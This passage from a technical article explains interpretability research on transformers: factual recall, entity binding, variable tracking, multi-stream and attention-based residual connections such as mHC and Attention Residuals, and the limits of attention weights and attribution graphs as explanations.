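For the first step, Geva and colleagues decoded the state at the subject's last token with the logit lens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs at this position reduced that share by about 88% in GPT-2, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. The lens is less reliable in early layers, as they acknowledge, so it may overstate how gradually the facts appear.

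Experiments that blocked attention supported the other two steps. When the last position could not attend to the subject in a range of middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The researchers blocked several layers at a time because information blocked in one layer might still cross in a neighbouring one.

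In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the answer as its top token under the lens. In the subject's state, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads do more than pass on the top-ranked token from that state.

Some heads may supply the fact themselves. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten tokens that some head's full OV circuit raised most for one of the subject's tokens. Like a successor head, such a head transfers information without copying the token. But if an MLP has already written "Apple" into the subject's state, a head can copy that content to the last position.

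### What later work has changed

Later studies keep the broad picture but find that each step is more complicated. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that models recall a fact through several separate mechanisms. None is sufficient alone, but their contributions add up to the right answer.

The role of early MLPs also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, added noise to the subject's embedding and then restored the original output of one component at a time. Restoring early MLPs recovered the most probability for the right answer in GPT-2 and Llama models, while restoring early attention layers recovered the most in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model is a distilled version of Qwen, so it adds little independent evidence.

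The tests on Qwen gave conflicting results. Corrupting the early attention outputs while restoring the rest of the state hardly reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the test, and point to another experiment in which zeroing attention outputs did more damage than zeroing MLP outputs. If they are right, researchers can't assume that a method for locating facts in GPT-2 will find them in the same kind of component in other models.

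Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers the subject's state has to pass through. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first froze the state at "Angela Merkel" after each layer and found the earliest layer at which the model could still answer "German". They then looked for layers below that point that they could skip. In their illustration, the embedding goes straight into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 goes straight into layer 8, while the layers between process the state for "Bill Gates". If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process "Angela Merkel".

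For most facts, the necessary processing ended in the early to middle layers, as in the 2023 account. But it usually took more than one layer, and the layers were often not adjacent. Skip connections make this possible because they carry a state past layers that add nothing useful, so later layers can still read it. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually longer and deeper, that produced the same answer. These findings might explain why researchers can change a fact by editing layers other than the ones where tracing seems to locate it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works if it disrupts any necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there.

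Recalling facts that change over time involves another route, which carries the date. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has different correct answers for 2010 and 2020. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on such prompts, with the year placed at the start. In early and middle layers, the subject's tokens attend to the year. From the middle layers onward, the last position also attends to the year directly, and upper MLPs use the year to favour the right club. Blocking the relation's words from attending to the year had little effect.

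Niwa and colleagues tested the route through the subject by patching the state at the subject's last token from a run with one year into a run with another. The patch raised the logit of the first year's answer, lowered the second year's and hardly affected answers for other years. A general "2010" vector estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The year therefore changes what the state contains about Ronaldo in particular. The model used both routes on most prompts, in a balance that depended on the relation.

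### Which attribute belongs to whom

Suppose a prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asks for Bob's city. The model has to recall a capital, but first it has to pick the right country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models mark the states of each pair with matching vectors, which they call binding IDs. If a is the country in pair k, its state is approximately

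f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) the pair. The person's state has the same form, with its own vector for pair k.

They estimated the difference between the vectors for the two pairs by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's should swap which person goes with each country, without changing the countries themselves. In a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave Bob's city for Alice and Alice's for Bob. Swapping the vectors for the people had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to 97% or more, and random vectors of the same length had no effect.

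The vectors also work across tasks. On the capitals task with three pairs, where chance is 33%, accuracy was 88% with vectors from the same task and 71% with vectors from a task about coloured shapes. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering format in which the model linked entities and attributes in another way. They suspect that some attention heads compare binding IDs, in which case the IDs would be part of the QK circuit's input, but they did not identify these heads.

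Matching becomes less reliable with longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used a pair of prompts to separate three ways of finding the answer. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They patched the state at the last position from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves the answer.

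| Mechanism | What the patched state would contain | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The answer is in the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The question is about Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

All three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B, and many other answers came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms helped the model find the exact group there.

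A model needs pointers because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the mask lets "tea" attend to "Tim" but not the reverse, so the state at "Tim" contains no information from "tea". If the question is "Who loves tea?", a head therefore can't find "Tim" by searching for a state that contains "tea". The model first has to obtain a pointer to "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the patched state held a pointer or the answer itself by replacing the second prompt's answer with "cod", a word absent from the original prompt. Patching just before retrieval did not make Gemma answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to refer to. Patching one layer later did, because by then the state contained the word.

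They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

score(i) = w_pos N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex [i = l] + w_ref [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups picked out by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weight w_pos is constant across the list, while w_lex depends on the place of group l and w_ref on the place of group r. The formula's predictions for Gemma had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's average probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that always chose exactly group p scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups alike. The bell curve alone scored 0.69 to 0.84, so much of the gain comes from letting the position be imprecise. The formula describes averages over 150 patches for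 each combination of groups, so it may predict individual answers less well.

A positional mechanism can be compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that changing the position codes of the people or countries hardly affected the answers, because the two papers use "position" differently. The positional mechanism uses a group's place in the list, and a binding ID also marks the first pair, the second pair and so on. Once the state contains that mark, changing the code for the token's place in the text does not necessarily remove it. Feng and Steinhardt's tests also used only two or three pairs, too few for the middle of a list to become a problem.

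Filler text between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism. With 10,000 filler tokens, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except in the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this might explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

### Following a chain of variables

A model sometimes has to find one item before it can find the next. In the program "b = 8, q = b, z = q", the value of z is three steps away. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a model on 450,000 programs of 17 lines, with chains of up to four steps and other assignments as distractors. The model has only 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers, but because they trained it from scratch, they could watch the mechanism develop.

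At first, the model learned only that the answer is a number, and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to choose numbers from the first two lines, which raised accuracy to 56% because long chains often start there. Much later, it learned to follow the chains, and accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9%.

Wu and colleagues traced the route by patching in states from programs with a different starting number. In many programs, the number moved along the chain one assignment at a time. Head 5 in layer 6 did most of the first transfer, heads in layers 7 to 9 did the next ones, and three heads in layer 11 moved the result to the last position. One head, in layer 8, took part in two steps. Between transfers, skip connections carried the number through the layers at each position until a later head read it.

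The model kept the early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the last position still picked it up after layer 1, and patching the state there changed the answer more than 80% of the time. The model used the chain mechanism when the shortcut would have failed. The tracing is less complete for four-step programs, where the signal vanished after the second stop even though the model solved the task.

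Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as addressable memory, with variable names as the addresses and numbers as the contents. They found 10 directions that represented the numbers and 26 that represented the names. Swapping only these directions between programs had the expected effect in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. They used a classifier to select the directions, so the warning from Makelov and colleagues about patching such directions applies here. But patching whole states and individual heads, which does not depend on the classifier, showed the same movement along the chain.

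## Models that learn what their skip connections carry

An ordinary skip connection carries everything forward with a weight of one, whatever the text. Some recent language models learn these weights and partly compute them from the text, much as an attention head computes its attention pattern. Researchers can use these models to test whether a model that can carry information forward selectively will do so.

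Hyper-connections give each position several residual streams, and the model learns how to read from, write to and mix them. Attention Residuals let each sublayer (either all the attention heads of one layer or that layer's MLP) draw on the separate outputs of earlier sublayers.

### Several streams at each position

Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections in 2024. The model starts with the same embedding in each of n streams. At every sublayer it then applies three sets of learned weights:

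- the read map r, n numbers that combine the streams into the one vector the sublayer works on
- the write map w, n numbers that set how strongly the sublayer's output is added to each stream
- the mixing matrix M, n by n numbers that recombine the streams as they pass the sublayer.

If the rows of X are the streams at one position and F is the sublayer, the update is

X′ = M X + wᵀ F(r X)

With one stream and all weights equal to one, this is the ordinary skip connection, x + F(x). Each map has a fixed part and a part that depends on the current streams, so the weights can differ from token to token.

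The extra streams add little arithmetic, because the sublayer still processes a single vector. But the mixing matrices multiply together, so whatever the streams contain at layer 5 reaches layer 30 only after every matrix in between has acted on it. If the rows and columns of each matrix summed to 1.1, the sum of the streams would grow about 3,600-fold over the 86 sublayers of a 43-layer model, even if no sublayer added anything. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found nearly this much growth in a model with 27 billion parameters. The largest row or column sum of the product of its matrices peaked at about 3,000. The model's loss also jumped unexpectedly at around step 12,000 of training.

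Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to one. Each new stream is therefore a weighted average of the old ones, so none of its entries can exceed the largest entry in the old streams. Mixing also leaves the sum of the streams unchanged, because the columns sum to one.

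The combined length of the streams can't grow either. Every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of matrices that only reorder the streams. Reordering doesn't change the combined length, and averaging vectors of equal length can't produce a longer one. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so these limits hold across any number of sublayers.

Suppose a model has two streams, (4,0) and (0,2), and a mixing matrix with 0.75 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. With a read map of (0.9, 0.5), the sublayer receives 0.9 × (4,0) + 0.5 × (0,2) = (3.6, 1). It outputs (0,2), and the write map is (0.5, 1).

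| Stage | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sublayer | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, 2) |
| After mixing | (3, 0.5) | (1, 1.5) | (4, 2) |
| After the write | (3, 1.5) | (1, 3.5) | (4, 5) |

Mixing preserves the streams' sum but halves their difference, from (4,−2) to (2,−1). Ten such mixings would shrink the difference about a thousandfold. Unless sublayers keep writing different amounts to different streams, mixing makes the streams alike, just as repeated attention makes positions alike. The constraint applies only to what the streams carry forward. Sublayers still add new vectors, as the last row shows, so the streams can get longer.

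The matrices are only approximately doubly stochastic. The model makes all entries positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. Xie and colleagues measured a largest gain of about 1.6 across the whole model, down from 3,000. *mHC-lite* notes that the remaining error can accumulate with depth and proposes a method that avoids the repeated rescaling.

In DeepSeek's tests of its own design, the 27-billion-parameter mHC model ended training with a loss 0.021 lower than an ordinary model's and did better on all eight benchmarks. The unconstrained version also beat the ordinary model on all eight, so the constraint mainly adds stability. DeepSeek measured a 6.7% increase in training time for mHC with four streams.

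### How DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its four streams

DeepSeek later built mHC into DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the maps at all 86 sublayers on 512 passages of web text.

They first counted how many streams each sublayer effectively uses. If the weights in a read or write map, rescaled to sum to one, are p₁ to p₄, the effective number is

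1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

Four equal weights give 4, and weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give 1.85. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. At a given sublayer, about 90% of the tokens in a passage shared the same dominant stream. The dominant stream varied with depth. Stream 0 or 1 was the main source for 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0 to 21, and stream 2 or 3 was the main source for 36 of the 42 in layers 22 to 42. Of all the sublayers, 38% read mainly from one stream and wrote mainly to another.

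The streams mixed only weakly, and mostly in the first half of the model. Zhao and colleagues report how far the matrices depart from the identity matrix, which would not mix the streams at all. Their figures imply that, at an average sublayer, a stream took about 9% of its content from the other three in layers 0 to 21 and about 2% in later layers.

They then changed the maps without retraining the model. The table shows how this affected the average score across six benchmarks and perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

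| Change | Perplexity | Average score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the three largest read weights | +2.4% | −0.4 |
| Keep only the three largest write weights | +2.7% | −0.1 |
| Keep only the two largest read weights | +12.1% | −2.9 |
| Keep only the two largest write weights | +14.0% | −6.6 |
| No mixing in layers 22 to 42 | +1.9% | 0.0 |
| No mixing in layers 0 to 21 | +41.4% | not reported |
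| Fixed average mixing in layers 0 to 21 | +0.2% | −0.3 |

With only two write weights at each sublayer, the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 96% to 58%, so an effective number of two does not mean that two streams are enough.

The last row is the most direct evidence on whether skip connections have become selective. Each early mixing matrix in DeepSeek-V4-Flash could change with every token, yet replacing it with its average over many texts made almost no difference. Although this mixing is learned, it works almost as if it were fixed. An induction head would stop working if its attention pattern were averaged in this way, because the position it has to attend to is different in every text. Zhao and colleagues did not run this test on the read and write maps, which may depend more on the token.

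The 41% increase is harder to interpret because removing the mixing, like zero ablation, gives later sublayers inputs they never received in training. The result shows that this trained model depends on its early mixing, but a model trained without mixing might do as well. Zhao and colleagues mention a newer model, Tencent's Hy4-preview, which has four streams and does not mix them.

In unconstrained hyper-connections, most of the gain seems to come from mixing. Xie and colleagues found that learning only the mixing matrix lowered the loss by 0.022, and learning the read and write maps as well increased the gain to only 0.027. This result does not carry over to mHC, where learning the mixing matrix alone would give no gain. The streams start out identical, a fixed uniform write map adds the same vector to each, and averaging identical streams leaves them unchanged. Mixing can help in mHC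 only once the write maps have made the streams different.

In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to give each task its own stream. They added streams to ModernBERT, an encoder, and trained it to search documents both by matching words and by matching meaning. When both tasks used all the streams, a two-stream model scored 0.431 on average over 13 search benchmarks, no better than the same model with one stream. Giving each task its own stream raised the score to 0.449. The benefit remained when the researchers fixed every mixing matrix to the identity, so it came from how the model read from and wrote to the streams. An encoder fine-tuned for search may not behave like a language model, but the result supports the view that separate streams can be useful without mixing.

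### Smaller models, and streams that look alike

Some models with hyper-connections use their streams differently from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. According to Zhao and colleagues, Alimaskina and colleagues (2026) studied models with 120 or 360 million parameters and found that a single stream was dominant throughout, with almost no mixing. Making the streams less alike at the start of training reduced this dominance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also mixes little in its second half, but its dominant stream changes with depth. The two studies differ in model size, training data and type of hyper-connection, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

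Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested whether streams can substitute for one another. They trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams, and ran it with two of the streams set to zero at one layer. They then restored one of the two and calculated

recovery = 1 − D_restored / D_both

where D_both is the change in the model's predictions with both streams missing, and D_restored is the change with one of them back. Both are KL divergences, and both runs used the read, write and mixing weights from a normal run.

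Streams with similar contents are not always interchangeable. Streams 1 and 3 had similar contents, but when both were missing, restoring stream 3 recovered 82% and restoring stream 1 recovered only 67%. When streams 0 and 2 were missing, restoring stream 0 recovered 81% and restoring stream 2 recovered 75%.

Peng and colleagues interpret the high mutual recovery of streams 0 and 2 as redundancy, but the measure can exaggerate redundancy. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so if two streams each contributed a separate half of the same change in the logits, restoring one would recover 75%. The changes in these experiments were not small, so this calculation is only a reason for caution. The model was also weak, answering only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, so the experiments measure changes in its predictions rather than in its accuracy.

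### Attention over depth

Extra streams still sum many outputs together. The Kimi team's *Attention Residuals* (2026) gives up the running sum. The model keeps the embedding v₀ and the output v_i of every sublayer at a position, and the input to sublayer l is

h_l = α₀ v₀ + α₁ v₁ + … + α_{l−1} v_{l−1}

The weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and sum to one. The score for source i is q_lᵀ RMSNorm(v_i), where q_l is a learned vector for sublayer l. The normalisation stops long vectors from getting large weights merely because they are long.

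In the earlier example of erasure, the vectors (1,0,0,0), (0,2,0,0) and (−1,0,0,3) added up to a state in which the 1 was gone. With Attention Residuals, a later sublayer that gives the three vectors weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 receives (0.7, 0.2, 0, 0.3), which recovers most of the 1. The next sublayer can use weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and receive (0, 1.6, 0, 0.3). Neither choice of weights affects what later sublayers can retrieve. The input also can't grow with depth as an ordinary stream does, because a weighted average is never longer than its longest source.

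An attention head computes its query from the current state, whereas this mechanism's query, q_l, is the same for every token of every text. The weights over depth therefore depend on the text only through the vectors being scored. Each sublayer receives whole vectors, each multiplied by a single number, while a head moves a low-rank part of a state. The sublayer also draws only on its own position, so the mechanism transfers nothing between positions. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) makes the mechanism more like attention heads by running several independent softmaxes over depth at each sublayer.

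Sebastian Raschka points out in his explainer, also titled *Attention Residuals*, that the queries start at zero, which gives all sources equal weight. The input is then the ordinary sum divided by the number of sources, and the normalisation that follows cancels the division. Training therefore starts from ordinary skip connections, and the model must learn any selectivity.

Storing every output takes a lot of memory and communication when training runs across many chips. The block version divides the sublayers into groups and adds up the outputs within each group as usual. It applies the softmax only to the embedding, the sums of finished groups and the running sum of the current group. Using about eight groups kept most of the benefit. In the Kimi team's experiments, this version matched an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. The team also trained a 48-billion-parameter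 model on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better than the ordinary design on every task they tested. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the block version, with four layers in each group.

### Large weights with small effects

Attention Residuals produce a number for how much each sublayer draws on each earlier source, which researchers otherwise have to estimate. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tests whether these numbers indicate which sources matter, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 28 layers and the block version of Attention Residuals. Each of the 200 prompts listed keys with their values and asked for the value of one key, with four answers to choose from.

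He sorted the sources into four kinds: the embedding, the current group's unfinished sum, the last completed group, and all older groups. He then set the weights on one kind to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell.

| Source | Weight in attention | Drop when removed there | Weight in MLPs | Drop when removed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
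| Embedding | 19.5% | 0.13 | 22.8% | 6.38 |
| Current group | 33.8% | 2.44 | 60.3% | 1.25 |
| Last completed group | 9.9% | 0.02 | 8.5% | 0.06 |
| Older groups | 36.8% | 1.89 | 8.3% | −0.19 |

The source with the largest weight never has the largest effect. In the MLPs, the embedding has less than half the weight of the current group but five times the effect. The last completed group has about 9% of the weight in both kinds of sublayer, and removing it from both at once changed almost nothing. Removing the embedding from both cut accuracy from 54% to 23.5%, which is about what guessing would give.

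Nearly all of the embedding's effect came from MLPs in the first third of the model, and most of the effect of older groups came from attention in the last third. Early MLPs have few sources besides the embedding, so the rescaling makes their input quite different from usual, which may inflate the largest number in the table. Still, the result fits the importance of GPT-2 small's first MLP on the Mary-and-John task.

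Javadov also ran the test on an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size, which had never learned any routing weights. He loaded it into the same software with weights set by a formula, which put 84% on the current group regardless of the text. The software reported these weights just as it reported the learned ones, but routing weights are informative only if the model was trained with them.

The evidence comes from one trained model and one artificial task. The weights in the table are averages at the last position over prompts the model got right, while the drops are averages over all 200 prompts, so the two do not cover exactly the same prompts. Javadov adds that a source whose removal has no effect may still carry information if other sources can replace it.

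### What changes for circuit analysis

Most methods for tracing information assume one residual stream, as Peng and colleagues note, and assume that skip connections carry everything with a weight of one. Virtual weights, the products W_I W_O that link one component's output to a later one's input, need the smallest correction. With several streams, the read, write and mixing maps multiply whole vectors by numbers and never rearrange their entries. The matrix W_I W_O therefore stays the same, apart from one factor in front. If sublayer a does the writing and sublayer b the reading, the factor is

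c = r_b M_{b−1} … M_{a+1} w_aᵀ

In the two-stream example, the sublayer wrote its output with weights (0.5, 1). Mixing the streams once more with the same matrix changes these weights to (0.625, 0.875). A later sublayer that reads with weights (0.8, 0.2) then receives that output multiplied by 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.675. With Attention Residuals, the output is multiplied by the softmax weight instead, and in the block version all sublayers in a completed group share the same weight.

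| | Ordinary skip connection | Several streams | Attention Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor on W_I W_O | 1 | r_b M_{b−1} … M_{a+1} w_aᵀ | Softmax weight on the source |
| Can the text change the factor? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What a patch has to replace to override all earlier work at a position | One state | All n streams | The embedding and every stored output or group sum |

Because the factor can depend on the text, researchers must choose whether to freeze the maps or recompute them after a change, as they already do with attention patterns. Freezing the maps keeps the contributions additive but leaves out any effect of the change on the maps, while recomputing them includes that effect but gives up exact addition. Freezing the mixing matrices probably makes little difference in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where even an average matrix worked almost as well, but nobody has shown this for the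 other maps or for Attention Residuals.

In mHC, mixing preserves the sum of the streams, so this sum changes almost as the residual stream does in an ordinary model. Each sublayer's output is added to it once, multiplied by the total of that sublayer's write weights. In the example, the sublayer's output was (0,2) and its write weights total 1.5, so the sum rose by (0,3). Every vector written is therefore present in the sum. But sublayers read their own weighted combinations of the streams rather than the sum, so a vector's presence is even weaker evidence that it is used than it would be in an ordinary model.

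Attention Residuals require a bigger change. In an ordinary model, everything a position has computed so far has to pass through its current state, so patching that state replaces all of it. With Attention Residuals, later sublayers can bypass the patch by reading older outputs directly. The logit lens has a similar problem. If a name doesn't show up in the input to sublayer 20, that may be because sublayer 20 gave the name's source a low weight, and sublayer 21 may give it a high one.

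Neither design moves information between positions, and one can still divide each head into a QK and an OV circuit once the read map or the softmax has produced its input. The two routes therefore still differ reliably in direction, since skip connections carry information through the layers at one position while attention heads move it between positions. Skip connections are fixed and attention heads are selective in ordinary transformers, but not in every language model.

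The rule that a head reads only states at its own depth also has exceptions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Representation and Reducing KV Cache via Skip Connections*, trained models in which half the heads in every layer after the first reuse values computed in layer 1. Such a head computes its attention weights from states at its own depth, but the values it moves are computed from the embeddings, so a skip connection in effect runs through the head. This lowered perplexity and reduced the memory for storing keys and values by about a quarter. For these heads, the copying test that multiplies W_U, W_O, W_V and W_E should work even in deep layers, with W_V taken from layer 1, because their values contain nothing added by earlier heads or MLPs.

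## What a traced route explains about behaviour

Researchers who trace a route through a model often conclude that the route explains the model's answer. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The state at an earlier position contained some information.
2. An attention head moved that information to a later position.
3. Skip connections carried it forward from there to the output.
4. Removing the route changes the answer.
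5. Therefore the route explains the answer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". When researchers at Anthropic first traced this prompt, they found a strong link from the first "Sally" to the logit of "Sally" at the end. Kamath and colleagues call this an unhelpful explanation because it leaves out why the model attended to "Sally". A head that copies whatever it attends to would have copied "sad" if it had attended to that word instead.

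The head's contribution is the easiest part of the argument to establish. Given the attention weights, A_ij W_O W_V x_j is exactly what the head moved from position j to position i. Showing that the information came only from position j is harder, because other positions may have held it too. Skip connections guarantee that the head's output stays in the sum passed to later layers, but a later component may not respond to it.

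Researchers test whether a model used a route by removing it. This test can mislead, because later components may compensate for the loss, or the removal may put the model in a state it never normally reaches. Even a perfect test would show only that the answer depends on the route, and an answer depends on many things. For example, removing the first MLP of GPT-2 small reverses the model's preference between "Mary" and "John", but this does not mean that the MLP explains why the model chose "Mary".

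A traced route can correctly describe one run and still give the wrong prediction for a prompt that differs only in the order of the options. Suppose a model answers a question with three options, and the correct one is B. A head at the last position gives option B a weight of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, and copies the letter of the option it attends to. If the contents of B and C are swapped, C becomes the correct option. With the same attention weights, the head would still copy mostly "B". But a model that can identify the correct option would shift its attention to C, so a prediction based on the original weights would be wrong.

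A traced route can show whether a model took a name from the prompt or from its weights, or which of several inserted values affected an output. To predict what the model would do with a different prompt, a researcher also has to know what determines the attention pattern.

### Attention weights as explanations

Researchers had earlier disputed a simpler claim, that a large attention weight on a word means the word was important for the output. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against treating attention weights as explanations, and Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that their argument went too far. According to Barez and colleagues, the debate was a response to many studies that visualised attention in early transformers.

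The claim can fail even for a single head. If two positions have the same value vector, swapping their attention weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 doesn't change the head's output.

Elhage and colleagues responded to this debate by showing that, at least in models that consist only of attention heads, one can read an attention pattern directly when a head acts alone, reading bare token embeddings and writing straight to the logits. A token's effect on the logits through that head is then its attention weight times a fixed column of the head's full OV circuit, which has an entry for every possible next token. When heads compose, the pattern can be misleading because an earlier head may have changed the query, the key or the value.

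In the induction circuit, the attention pattern of one head is informative about its role, while that of another is misleading. The induction head attends to a token and predicts that it will come next, so its pattern reflects what it does. The previous-token head's pattern suggests that it supplies the neighbouring word as context for the next prediction, but its main role in this circuit is to help the induction head find the right token to attend to.

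Elhage and colleagues add that gradients could miss this too. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes in its scores barely change its attention weights. Raising a score by 0.1 increases a weight of 0.5 by about 0.025, but a weight of 0.99 by only about 0.001. A gradient-based method would therefore give little credit to the token before the attended one, although that token determined where the head attended.

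Larger models contain similar cases. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends between places and people. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. It did so because an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written features for Zambia into the state at "a".

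The later head seems to respond to places that do not belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the original text, so that the two places matched, the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. For the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. But many of the head's other examples did not clearly fit this account, and Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what it does.

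Heads act entirely alone only in a model with one attention layer and no MLPs. In a deeper model, almost every head reads states that other components have already changed. Its attention pattern still shows which positions it reads from, but the information at a position may have little to do with the word there.

### What attribution graphs hold fixed

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace content instead of attention weights. Researchers first train transcoders, networks that approximate a model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are mainly the active features, and its links show how much each one contributed to later features and to the logits. Error nodes represent what the features miss.

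The links add up because the researchers freeze the attention patterns, so a link between two positions is the sum of everything that heads, or chains of heads, carried from one to the other. The graph doesn't show which heads were involved or why they attended where they did. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) makes the same point about other methods that build circuits from features, which also treat attention as a constant.

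To find the heads behind a link, Kamath and colleagues break the link into one term for each head:

contribution of a head = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) A_ts

Here a_s and a_t are the strengths of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions, and A_ts is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The term in brackets measures how well the head turns the source feature into the target feature. Suppose one head has a bracketed term of 2 and an attention weight of 0.1, while another has a bracketed term of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8. If both features have a strength of 1, the heads contribute 0.2 and 0.4, so the second contributes more even though its bracketed term is smaller. Researchers can then ask why these heads attended to the source.

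### A banana that is yellow or red

To answer that question, Kamath and colleagues split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, as they did for the multiple-choice question about World War II. Their most revealing example is a question about whether a banana is yellow. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if the prompt has "red" instead of "yellow".

The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls that bananas are yellow and compares this with the colour in the question. They traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" back to a feature for discordant statements. Both got much of their input from features at "banana". Many of the features there were general ones for nouns, and the differences between the two prompts did not explain why one led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant".

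The heads that carried the links did differ. What the researchers call concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the colour does not. Suppose that the colour that suits a head gives "banana" a score of 3, the other colour gives it −3, and all the other positions together count as much as one position with a score of 0. Softmax then produces these weights on "banana":

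| Head | Question says "yellow" | Question says "red" | What the head writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance | 0.95 | 0.05 | Plausible property |
| Discordance | 0.05 | 0.95 | Discordant statement |

Each head moves the same information from "banana" in both cases, and only the attention weight differs. The colour affects these heads only through their queries. A graph with frozen attention patterns cannot show that influence, so it would omit the comparison that decides between "Yes" and "No".

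Experiments supported this account. In the prompt with "yellow", the researchers strengthened a feature for red and weakened one for yellow, only in the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one sign of a mismatch may be enough to reject it.

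The same heads help the model check sums. The model outputs "Yes" when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23 and "No" when the 5 is changed to a 6. The queries at "23" contain features for numbers five apart, which match a 5 but not a 6. Here too, the researchers found no clear sign that the model first computes the sum and then compares it with 23.

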